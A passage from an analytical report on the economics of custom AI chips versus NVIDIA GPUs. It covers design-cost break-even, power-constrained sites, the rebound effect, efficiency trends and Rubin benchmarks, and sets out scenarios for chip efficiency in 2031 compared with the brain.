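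A second, narrower design is harder to justify, because the company has already stopped paying NVIDIA's margin. Suppose a company with its own general AI chip considers designing another for a single kind of model. The new chip would use 20 per cent less energy but cost the same to manufacture. The electricity saved is worth about $1,000 for each GPU's worth of work, so the chips would have to do the work of nearly 490,000 GPUs to recover a design cost of $500 million. Each further step towards specialisation therefore needs a larger market, even though a narrower chip suits fewer customers.

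### How much of the saving is NVIDIA's margin

Epoch AI estimates that the performance an average dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At late-2025 prices, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100, and NVIDIA's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. The TPU and GB300 figures are not directly comparable, because the calculation uses what customers pay for NVIDIA's chips but what Google pays its manufacturing partners for TPUs.

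If NVIDIA's margin on the GB300 is also about 80 per cent, the GB300 would give 11.7 times the H100's performance per dollar at manufacturing cost, twice as much as the TPU. The true difference is smaller, because the TPU's price includes a partner's margin and Epoch AI's estimate of the B200's cost leaves out research and software. Still, the TPU's price advantage seems to come from who sells the chip rather than from its design.

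NVIDIA could therefore weaken the case for custom chips by lowering its prices. If it charged $17,000 for a GPU that costs $6,400 to make, its margin would still be 62 per cent. A rival design costing half a billion dollars would then have to replace 175,000 GPUs instead of 28,000 to recover its cost. Google, Amazon and OpenAI could still replace that many, but many smaller companies couldn't.

### More tokens from the same power supply

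Efficiency is worth much more when a site can't get more power. North American data centres have a large backlog of unfinished projects because they lack electricity, according to DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), a Taiwanese market report. Tan says Broadcom could ship significantly more chips than it forecasts, but he worries that customers may not have anywhere to install them on time. NVIDIA describes power as the ultimate constraint and argues that a site's revenue depends on how many tokens it produces per watt.

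The cost of a site gives a rough lower limit for that revenue. In June 2026 Broadcom and its financial partners arranged $35 billion for a one-gigawatt installation for Anthropic. If this covers the whole installation, each megawatt costs $35 million, or $7 million a year over five years. Electricity adds $0.9 million a year and other operating expenses about $1.3 million, by the earlier estimates. The site must then earn about $9.2 million a year per megawatt to cover its costs.

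If new chips produce 1.5 times as many tokens per watt, the owner can either produce the same number of tokens with less power or use all the power to produce more. The table is based on three assumptions: token prices stay the same, chips make up 60 per cent of the site's cost, and chips cost the same per token as before.

| Use of the more efficient chips | Value per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
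| Same output, a third less electricity | $0.3 million |
| Half as much output again: extra revenue | $4.6 million |
| Half as much output again: cost of the extra chips | −$2.1 million |
| Half as much output again: net gain | $2.5 million |

Extra output is worth more than eight times as much as the electricity saved. Over five years it is worth about $23,000 for each GPU replaced, so efficiency alone would repay a half-billion-dollar design after about 22,000 GPUs. The narrower chip with the 20 per cent energy saving would have to replace roughly 70,000 GPUs, instead of 490,000, to recover its design cost. A shortage of power therefore gives companies more reason to build specialised chips than high electricity prices do. Much of this incentive disappears if companies connect enough new sites or if token prices fall as supply grows.

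A fixed power supply can also make it sensible to run chips more slowly. NVIDIA offers software that keeps GPUs at their most efficient speed instead of their highest. It says this makes room for up to 30 per cent more GPUs in a 500-megawatt site, though it has a commercial interest in selling them. The same power limit could justify low-voltage designs like Etched's, even though they need more circuits for a given amount of work.

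### What companies have built and bought

OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had signed a term sheet, a preliminary agreement, with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. Installation was to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. At 1,250 watts per chip, 10 gigawatts would power 8 million chips, so spending half a billion dollars on the design would add only about $60 to the cost of each one. As of September 2026, Broadcom expected OpenAI to install more than 5 gigawatts by 2028, according to Reuters' *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026).

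OpenAI (2026) describes a cycle in which more efficient computing leads to better models, better models attract more customers, and their payments fund the next generation of hardware. The first part of this cycle is visible in the orders. But OpenAI still buys many GPUs, and TechRadar reports that NVIDIA agreed to guarantee $105 billion of financing for an OpenAI site in Ohio.

Google has the oldest programme. In April 2026 it announced separate TPUs for training and inference for the first time, the 8t and the 8i, a specialisation one would expect as volumes grow. Google now also sells TPUs to outside customers, which spreads the design cost over more chips. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of them in 2027 and earn $84 billion, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. That is $26 billion per gigawatt, more than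 twice the $12 billion that Broadcom expects. Google's price probably includes memory, other equipment and profit, so outside customers save less than Google does.

Amazon has shipped over a million custom chips, according to AI News. Meta and Microsoft also have their own, but Epoch AI finds that they make far fewer than Google and Amazon. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in April that delays to Meta's chip had increased demand for GPUs, and it slightly lowered its forecast for custom chips. Broadcom still expects to supply Meta with 3 gigawatts of chips by 2028.

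Anthropic mostly uses chips designed by other companies. Broadcom plans to deliver one gigawatt of TPUs to it in 2026 and another five in 2027. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was also hiring a team to design its own chips together with its models, which it can easily afford to try. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A design effort costing half a billion dollars would equal less than five days of that spending.

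#### NVIDIA and the start-ups

In December 2025 NVIDIA itself agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's specialised chip technology and hire many of Groq's engineers, which was NVIDIA's largest deal ever, according to Philpot. Designing 40 advanced chips would cost the same amount, so NVIDIA must have valued saving time, gaining the engineers, or keeping the technology from competitors.

The first result is the Groq 3, a chip for generating tokens quickly. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026), Vera Rubin systems still process the prompt and compute attention, while racks of Groq chips do the rest of the computation for each generated token. Each chip has 0.5 gigabytes of on-chip memory and a rack has 128 gigabytes, so a rack holds 256 chips. NVIDIA can sell this specialised chip without asking customers to give up their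 programmable ones.

Investors have also put large sums into new designs. Philpot reports that Etched raised $500 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that Cerebras raised $1 billion in February at $22 billion, shortly after OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from it. Etched raised another $700 million in August, so its 2026 funding would cover the design of two chips at half a billion dollars each, with little left for manufacturing. A large customer therefore matters more to a start-up than another round of funding.

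### Custom chips are growing faster than GPUs

Custom-chip shipments were on course to grow by 44.6 per cent in 2026, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Forecasters agree that custom chips will keep gaining, but not on when they will overtake GPUs. DIGITIMES expects them to do so in 2027, with shipments of 15.3 million custom chips and 10.7 million GPUs, according to its *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026). The research firm Omdia expects them to do so in 2028, with 10.5 million custom chips, according to IT之家's *Omdia：2028年AI-ASIC出货量超GPU* (2026). Omdia's custom-chip figure for 2028 is about a third lower than DIGITIMES's for 2027, so the two firms probably count different chips. In March, TrendForce expected custom chips to be in only about 40 per cent of AI servers by 2030.

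Counting chips also understates NVIDIA's position, because its chips are larger than most. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about half of all AI chips but supplied over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI.

Dollar forecasts for custom AI chips have quickly become outdated. In January 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence expected the whole market to reach $118 billion by 2033. Broadcom now forecasts AI revenue of $230 billion for its 2028 financial year. If 73 per cent of this comes from custom chips, Broadcom alone would sell $168 billion of them, more than Bloomberg Intelligence expected from the whole market five years later. The wide use of AI is clearly paying for specialised chips. But we can't tell from these sales figures how much buyers are paying for energy efficiency, because a company that only wanted to avoid NVIDIA's margin would place the same orders.

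### Flexibility and the risk that models change

In *特殊應用IC市場 擴張*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang argues that a GPU can process data, images and graphics as well as run AI, while a custom chip can only run AI. That flexibility matters to a cloud company that rents machines to many kinds of customers. A company that fills whole sites with language models gains little from the ability to process graphics, but it does need to run next year's models, which may use operations not yet invented.

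The price estimates above give an idea of how long a custom chip must remain useful. A $32,000 GPU that lasts five years costs $6,400 a year. Custom hardware that does the same work costs $17,000 and saves $570 of electricity a year. It is cheaper than the GPU only if it stays in use for at least

$17,000 ÷ ($6,400 + $570) ≈ 2.4 years

even before its design has cost anything. Chips have lasted longer than that so far. Developers published the last leading model trained on a given chip a median of 3.9 years after its release, Epoch AI found, and older chips can still run models after that. A chip for transformers in general would probably last long enough. A chip for one particular model probably wouldn't, unless it were much cheaper or faster, as Taalas says its chip is.

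OpenAI reduced this risk by keeping Jalapeño fairly general. That probably made the chip somewhat less efficient, but a company whose models change every few months has good reason to accept that.

Companies that move from GPUs to their own chips also have to pay for software. UDN's *客製化晶片放量 市調機構：ASIC 出貨量到2027年將成長三倍* reports that the research firm Counterpoint expects shortages of power and floor space to push cloud companies towards their own chips, but thinks they will need a great deal of software work to get the promised speed and energy savings. A company has to repeat part of this work for every new kind of chip, whereas NVIDIA spreads its software costs over all its customers.

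Buyers also care about time. Wong and colleagues write that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. One gigawatt of computing costs about $2.3 billion a quarter at the rate calculated above, more than four times the cost of designing a chip. A company would be better off filling its site with less efficient GPUs now than leaving it empty for three months waiting for a better chip.

### Factories, memory and engineers

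Custom chips mostly need the same scarce parts as GPUs, and a new design doesn't increase the supply of those parts. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory. DIGITIMES expects shortages of memory, circuit boards, the substrates that chips sit on, and a special glass cloth used in them to limit shipments in 2027. UDN's *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成*, which reports a TrendForce forecast from November 2026, adds advanced packaging to the list.

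Jalapeño uses less power than a GB300 for the same output, but about the same amount of memory, because it has about 50 per cent more memory per watt and also produces more tokens per watt. Its efficiency therefore lets OpenAI serve more users when power is the limit, but only saves electricity when memory is the limit. The Groq 3 avoids both main bottlenecks, because it keeps data in on-chip memory and Samsung makes it instead of TSMC.

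Engineers are scarce as well. Wong and colleagues report that chip complexity grows by about 50 per cent a year but designers' productivity by only 20 per cent, so each year's designs need about a quarter more work than the previous year's. A third of American semiconductor workers are over 55. Checking a design can take up to 70 per cent of the total effort. AI tools could reduce the work of designing chips, as they did for Jalapeño, and a lower design cost, F, would help narrow chips most. If AI cut that cost from $500 million to $100 million, a chip would need only a fifth as many buyers to recover it.

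### Why efficient chips may not reduce energy use

When efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, which can cancel the energy saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. With AI, a lower electricity bill alone would be unlikely to cancel the saving. If electricity is 6 to 10 per cent of the cost of AI, a chip that halves the energy per token makes AI only 3 to 5 per cent cheaper. Total energy use would rise only if that discount led people to more than double their use.

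The energy efficiency of chips has improved by about 40 per cent a year, but performance per dollar has improved slightly faster, so a dollar spent on chips still buys hardware that draws about the same power. Total electricity use therefore rises with total spending. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, much faster than efficiency.

At a site with a fixed power supply, the rebound is complete almost by definition, and the higher revenue may pay for another site.

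Efficiency accounts for only part of this growth. Demand also rose because models became more capable, and companies would have built many of the same data centres with older chips. More efficient chips use less energy for the same amount of AI work, but they are a poor way to limit the industry's total consumption as long as customers want more computing than they can get.

### Does the money help brain-like computation?

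The wide use of AI pays directly for chips that use less energy to do as much computing as a brain does, at least when many users share a model. Its effect on machines that work like brains is less certain.

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker described a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, for example, made slow progress for decades until researchers began to train them on GPUs. Custom chips could strengthen this effect. OpenAI says it optimised Jalapeño around the software and patterns of use that matter most for its leading models. This gives researchers a reason to design the next models to suit Jalapeño, and those models will then shape the next chip.

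Sparse networks, in which most units are inactive at any moment, can use more energy on a GPU than full networks do. An operation in a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units takes 14 to 18 times as much energy as one in its matrix units. If a sparse network skips nine tenths of its operations, but in a pattern too irregular for the matrix units, its arithmetic would use 1.4 to 1.8 times as much energy as that of the full network. It would have to skip more than 93 to 94 per cent of its operations to use less energy than the full network. A researcher who tested the sparse network on a GPU might therefore give up on it, even if a chip built for it could save most of the energy.

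Existing hardware doesn't entirely determine which models succeed, because the companies that train the largest models now also design chips. For example, Anthropic wants to develop models and chips together, and could in principle choose a model that runs badly on GPUs and build a chip for it. It would first have to show, on existing chips, that such a model works well at full size. Half a billion dollars is a small sum for Anthropic, but falling behind competitors while it tests an unfamiliar method is a much greater risk.

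Customers who want fast answers may do more for brain-like hardware than customers who want cheap ones. Processing requests in large batches makes tokens cheap, but a single mind can't use batching. Generating tokens quickly requires memory close to the arithmetic, which a single mind would also need, and NVIDIA's Groq deal suggests that the market for fast tokens is worth billions. The chips built for this market still have far too little memory. A rack of Groq 3 chips holds 128 gigabytes, so storing 59 terabytes, the low estimate for a brain's memory, would take about 460 racks. These chips also run models that have already been trained, and customers currently pay little for hardware that learns continually from one person or place.

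Robots could provide a market for such hardware, because they can't batch and have little power to spare, but the break-even condition is harder for them to meet. A half-billion-dollar design would add $500 to the cost of each robot if a company sold a million, but $50,000 if it sold 10,000. Until robots sell in large numbers, their makers will probably have to use chips developed for data centres, cars or phones.

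## How much more efficient could chips be within five years?

Leading AI chips perform about 40 per cent more operations per joule each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compared peak speeds on 16-bit numbers. The most efficient chips at the time were Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule, and NVIDIA's H100, at 1.4 × 10¹².

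In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the figure of roughly 40 per cent a year, but also said that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which is 29 per cent a year. Its example is closer to the lower rate, as it says NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 is about three times as efficient as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32 per cent a year.

| | At 40 per cent a year | At 29 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in five years | 5.4 times | 3.6 times |
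| Gain in ten years | 29 times | 13 times |
| Time to close a 5-fold gap | 5 years | 6 years |
| Time to close a 35-fold gap | 11 years | 14 years |
| Time to close a 1,000-fold gap | 21 years | 27 years |

On Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the gap is about 5-fold for Rubin and about 35-fold for the H100. Conventional chips probably can't reach the last row of the table, because the CMOS ceiling leaves Rubin room for only about a 120-fold improvement in efficiency on 8-bit numbers. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, chips would reach that ceiling in 14 years.

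The rate also depends heavily on the number format. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at 4 petaFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 1,800 watts, that is 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule, barely above MTIA's rate two years earlier.

| Rubin (2026) compared with the H100 (2022) | Gain in operations per joule | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers on both | 1.6 times | 12% |
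| 8-bit numbers on both | 3.4 times | 36% |
| 4-bit on Rubin, 8-bit on the H100 | 6.8 times | 61% |

NVIDIA's progress has slowed to about 12 per cent a year on the measure Epoch AI used in 2024. Most of the recent gain came from using more of the chip for calculations on numbers with fewer bits, which helps only as long as AI models can use such numbers.

### Where the past gains came from

The speed of a single NVIDIA chip rose about a thousandfold in a decade, from 3.9 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally splits this into four factors:

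16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

These are gains in speed per chip, but rated power also rose, from 235 watts for the K20X to 700 for the H100. Operations per joule therefore rose about 340-fold, or 79 per cent a year. That is far above Epoch AI's trend because Dally compares 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones and counts skipped zeros as work done. Without those two factors, operations per joule rose about 10-fold, or 26 per cent a year.

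#### Number formats

The factor of 16 came from cutting numbers to a quarter of their length, from 32 bits to 8. Chips have since moved to 4 bits, so repeating the gain this way would require 1-bit numbers. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits.

For storage, Rubin can use just over 3 bits per weight. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, describe a mode in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Each block of 512 weights shares a table of 8-bit values, which adds 64 ÷ 512 = 0.125 bits per weight. The eight values can be chosen to match where the weights cluster, whereas an ordinary 4-bit format has fixed spacing. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, would shrink from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090 and fit into four Rubins instead of six.

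This cuts the energy for fetching weights by about a quarter. But the chip still multiplies in 8 bits, at half its 4-bit speed, so the mode suits small batches and would slow down large ones. Weights of −1, 0 and 1, like those of the model that ran on Loihi 2, need only about 1.6 bits each, but that model had just 370 million weights. Shorter numbers might bring another factor of two within five years, but probably not much more.

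#### Instructions and manufacturing

Making instructions more complex can save little more energy. Overhead is down to 16 per cent of the energy of an 8-bit matrix instruction, so removing all of it would make the chip at most 1.2 times as efficient.

Manufacturing gains are slower but haven't stopped. NVIDIA says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as the H100. It draws 2.6 times as much power, so power per transistor has fallen by nearly 40 per cent in four years. That means about 1.6 times as many transistors per watt, which almost exactly matches the 1.6-fold gain on 16-bit numbers and suggests that manufacturing accounts for most of it. Dally's factor of 2.5 per decade is also about 1.6 over five years.

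#### Sparsity

Ibarra and colleagues say nobody used NVIDIA's older form of sparsity, in which two of every four weights are set to zero, because it required retraining the model. If so, Dally's last factor of two was mainly theoretical.

While a model runs, Rubin applies the same pattern to its activations, the numbers that pass between its steps. In attention, the chip calculates all the scores, keeps two of every four, and uses only those in the remaining steps. The model doesn't need retraining. NVIDIA calls this safe, but Ibarra and colleagues point out that the company has published no accuracy data and that discarding half the scores may do harm. The feature raises Rubin's peak speed on 4-bit numbers from 35 to 50 petaFLOP/s.

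| Source of gain | Decade to 2023, speed per chip | 2026 to 2031, operations per joule (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 1 to 2 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 1 to 1.2 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 1.3 to 7.7 |

The middle of the last range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 3.2, a little below what the 29 per cent trend would give. For the 40 per cent trend to hold until 2031, most of these sources would have to deliver close to their maximum.

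### What Rubin has delivered so far

Useful work per watt can grow faster than peak arithmetic, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. NVIDIA promises that Vera Rubin will deliver up to 10 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt, or up to 35 times when Groq 3 racks generate the tokens. Measurements since then range from less than 2 times to 30 times.

CoreWeave started running the first Vera Rubin rack in June 2026 and reported a tenfold gain over GB200 on DeepSeek R1. Ibarra and colleagues found that this figure compares Rubin with GB200 results from 2025 at about 150 tokens per second per user, the speed at which the ratio is largest. Against a GB300 with July 2026 software, Rubin's gain was close to twofold at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, about fourfold near 200, and 5.4-fold at 300, where the GB300 could barely run the model. Rubin was an engineering sample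 with immature software, so its lead should grow.

The results for agents differ more. In August NVIDIA measured up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt for Rubin on AgentX, at 160 tokens per second for each user. SemiAnalysis later ran the same benchmark and estimated that a gigawatt of Rubins would earn 39 per cent more revenue than a gigawatt of GB300s in their strongest configuration, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. Revenue and throughput are different measures, but a buyer who can choose the response speed should expect a gain closer to SemiAnalysis's figure than to NVIDIA's.

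#### An elevenfold gain, taken apart

In November NVIDIA (2026) published results from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark of coding agents and business tasks. The Rubin results are still provisional. Both systems ran Kimi K3 and generated at least 50 tokens per second for each user.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests served at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
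| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |
| Joules per token | 2.4 | 27 |

Rubin produced 28 times as many tokens per GPU as GB300 and 11 times as many per kilowatt. Most of this gain must come from better batching, since GB300 had one request per GPU and Rubin had 32. Rubin's memory is 2.8 times as fast, so it can serve more users while giving each at least 50 tokens per second. At two tokens per word, Rubin used about 5 joules per word for this work, slightly less than a person's brain uses per word in conversation.

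Gains from better batching can't continue at this rate. Once a chip keeps most of its peak throughput at the speeds customers want, further gains can come only from more efficient arithmetic and memory.

Training shows what remains when both chips already work on large batches. Rubin was up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra in MLPerf Training v6.1, according to NVIDIA (2026), which had promised up to four times Blackwell's training performance. MLPerf Inference results from September, reported in electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), put Rubin at up to 2.5 times GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1 and 3.7 times on Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images. If these are gains per GPU, Rubin's higher power rating of 1,800 watts instead of 1,400 reduces them:

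| Workload | Gain per GPU | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 2 | Up to 1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Up to 2.5 | Up to 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | Up to 3.7 | Up to 2.9 |

### After Rubin

NVIDIA's 2025 roadmap scheduled Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, for 2027 and a new architecture, Feynman, for 2028. Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman to use stacked chips and include instructions that avoid moving zeros. Both features address data movement, which is not among Dally's four factors. AMD's rival MI455X was due in small numbers in late 2026, but SemiWiki expects volume production only in 2027.

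Better chips save less at the level of a whole site. GPUs account for about 40 per cent of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If GPUs became 5.4 times as efficient and nothing else changed, the site would become only

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5.4) ≈ 1.5 times

as efficient. NVIDIA's plan for a Rubin site gives the GPUs a larger share, 1,800 of every 2,500 watts, which raises the result to 2.4. Processors, networks and power supplies therefore have to improve as well. Cooling has mostly done so already. NVIDIA says that a site needs 25 per cent more power than its Blackwell equipment uses, mainly for cooling, and only 10 per cent more with Rubin. Eliminating the rest would save another 9 per cent.

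### How long a new design takes

OpenAI's Jalapeño took about 16 months to reach the factory, and most of the chips are due about 25 months after that. On the same schedule, a chip begun in December 2026 would arrive in large numbers in the spring of 2030, and one begun after July 2028 would not do so until 2032 or later.

AI and faster design tools mainly shorten the first part. NVIDIA says running design software on GPUs makes work on critical parts of a chip up to 15 times faster, and that calculating the patterns for the masks now takes a night instead of two weeks. But even if AI cut the 16 months to 4, the whole project would still take 29 months, down from 41.

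Much of the remaining pace depends on factories. According to Epoch AI, the supply chain grows only as fast as its slowest link. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. New designs also need data centres to run in, and a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Developing the software for a chip can take months more. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports that new software made GB200 up to five times as fast in four months on tasks that need quick answers. Engineers have to write kernels, small programs for single steps such as a matrix multiplication, and tune them to each chip. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, so it can be introduced faster, but Feynman will need many new ones. AI could help more with this work than with manufacturing, since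 it already wrote much of Jalapeño's low-level software.

New chips spread quickly once they are in full production. Blackwell went from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of all AI computing power in 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects Rubin to pass half in 2027, according to Axios. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, about 60 per cent of installed computing power will always be less than a year old, so the chips in use in 2031 would be nearly as efficient as the newest ones.

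### Three cases for 2031

The multipliers below are for operations per joule, compared with Rubin. The last column divides Rubin's gap of about 5 by each multiplier.

| Case | Multiplier | What must go right | Gap per operation, Carlsmith's central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 3.6 to 5.4 | Models tolerate shorter numbers or more sparsity, and manufacturing keeps improving | 1.4 to 1.0 |
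| Trend plus a specialised design | 4.5 to 9 | The same, and the design arrives on time and still suits the models of 2031 | 1.1 to 0.6 |
| A new device that works | 10 to 50 | Factories can make it reliably by about 2029, and converters don't use up the saving | 0.5 to 0.1 |

The first case is the most likely. But if short numbers and sparsity stop adding gains, and only the 12 per cent a year improvement on 16-bit numbers continues, chips will be 1.8 times as efficient by 2031.

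The second case multiplies the trend by 1.25 to 1.7. The lower figure is Jalapeño's greatest possible lead over Rubin in pure arithmetic, and the higher one is its measured lead over GB300 on DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput. GPUs that keep to the trend close a 1.5-fold lead in 14 to 19 months, so timing matters a great deal. A chip with one model wired into it could save far more energy, but only while people want that model.

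The third case assumes that analogue circuits reach 1 to 5 femtojoules per operation, near the bottom of the range Mamaluy and colleagues set as a target. Rubin uses about 50 femtojoules per operation on 4-bit numbers. The flash array from IBM and Micron would have to become about 23 times as efficient just to reach ten times Rubin's efficiency on 8-bit numbers. Katti and colleagues report that the new kinds of memory factories already offer mostly store one bit per cell, while analogue computing needs many levels. They also report that devices still vary too much from one to the next. This case looks unlikely by 2031, given the 25 months Jalapeño needs to get from the factory to large-scale use.

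A single mind with its own weights would gain much less from the first two cases, because it needs memory more than arithmetic. Rubin holds 0.16 gigabytes per watt, up from 0.11 on the H100, an improvement of only 9 per cent a year. At that rate, in 2031 a mind with 59 terabytes of weights would still draw about 12,000 times as much power as a brain, compared with 18,000 times on Rubin today. A new memory device such as the flash array would help this mind even without better arithmetic.
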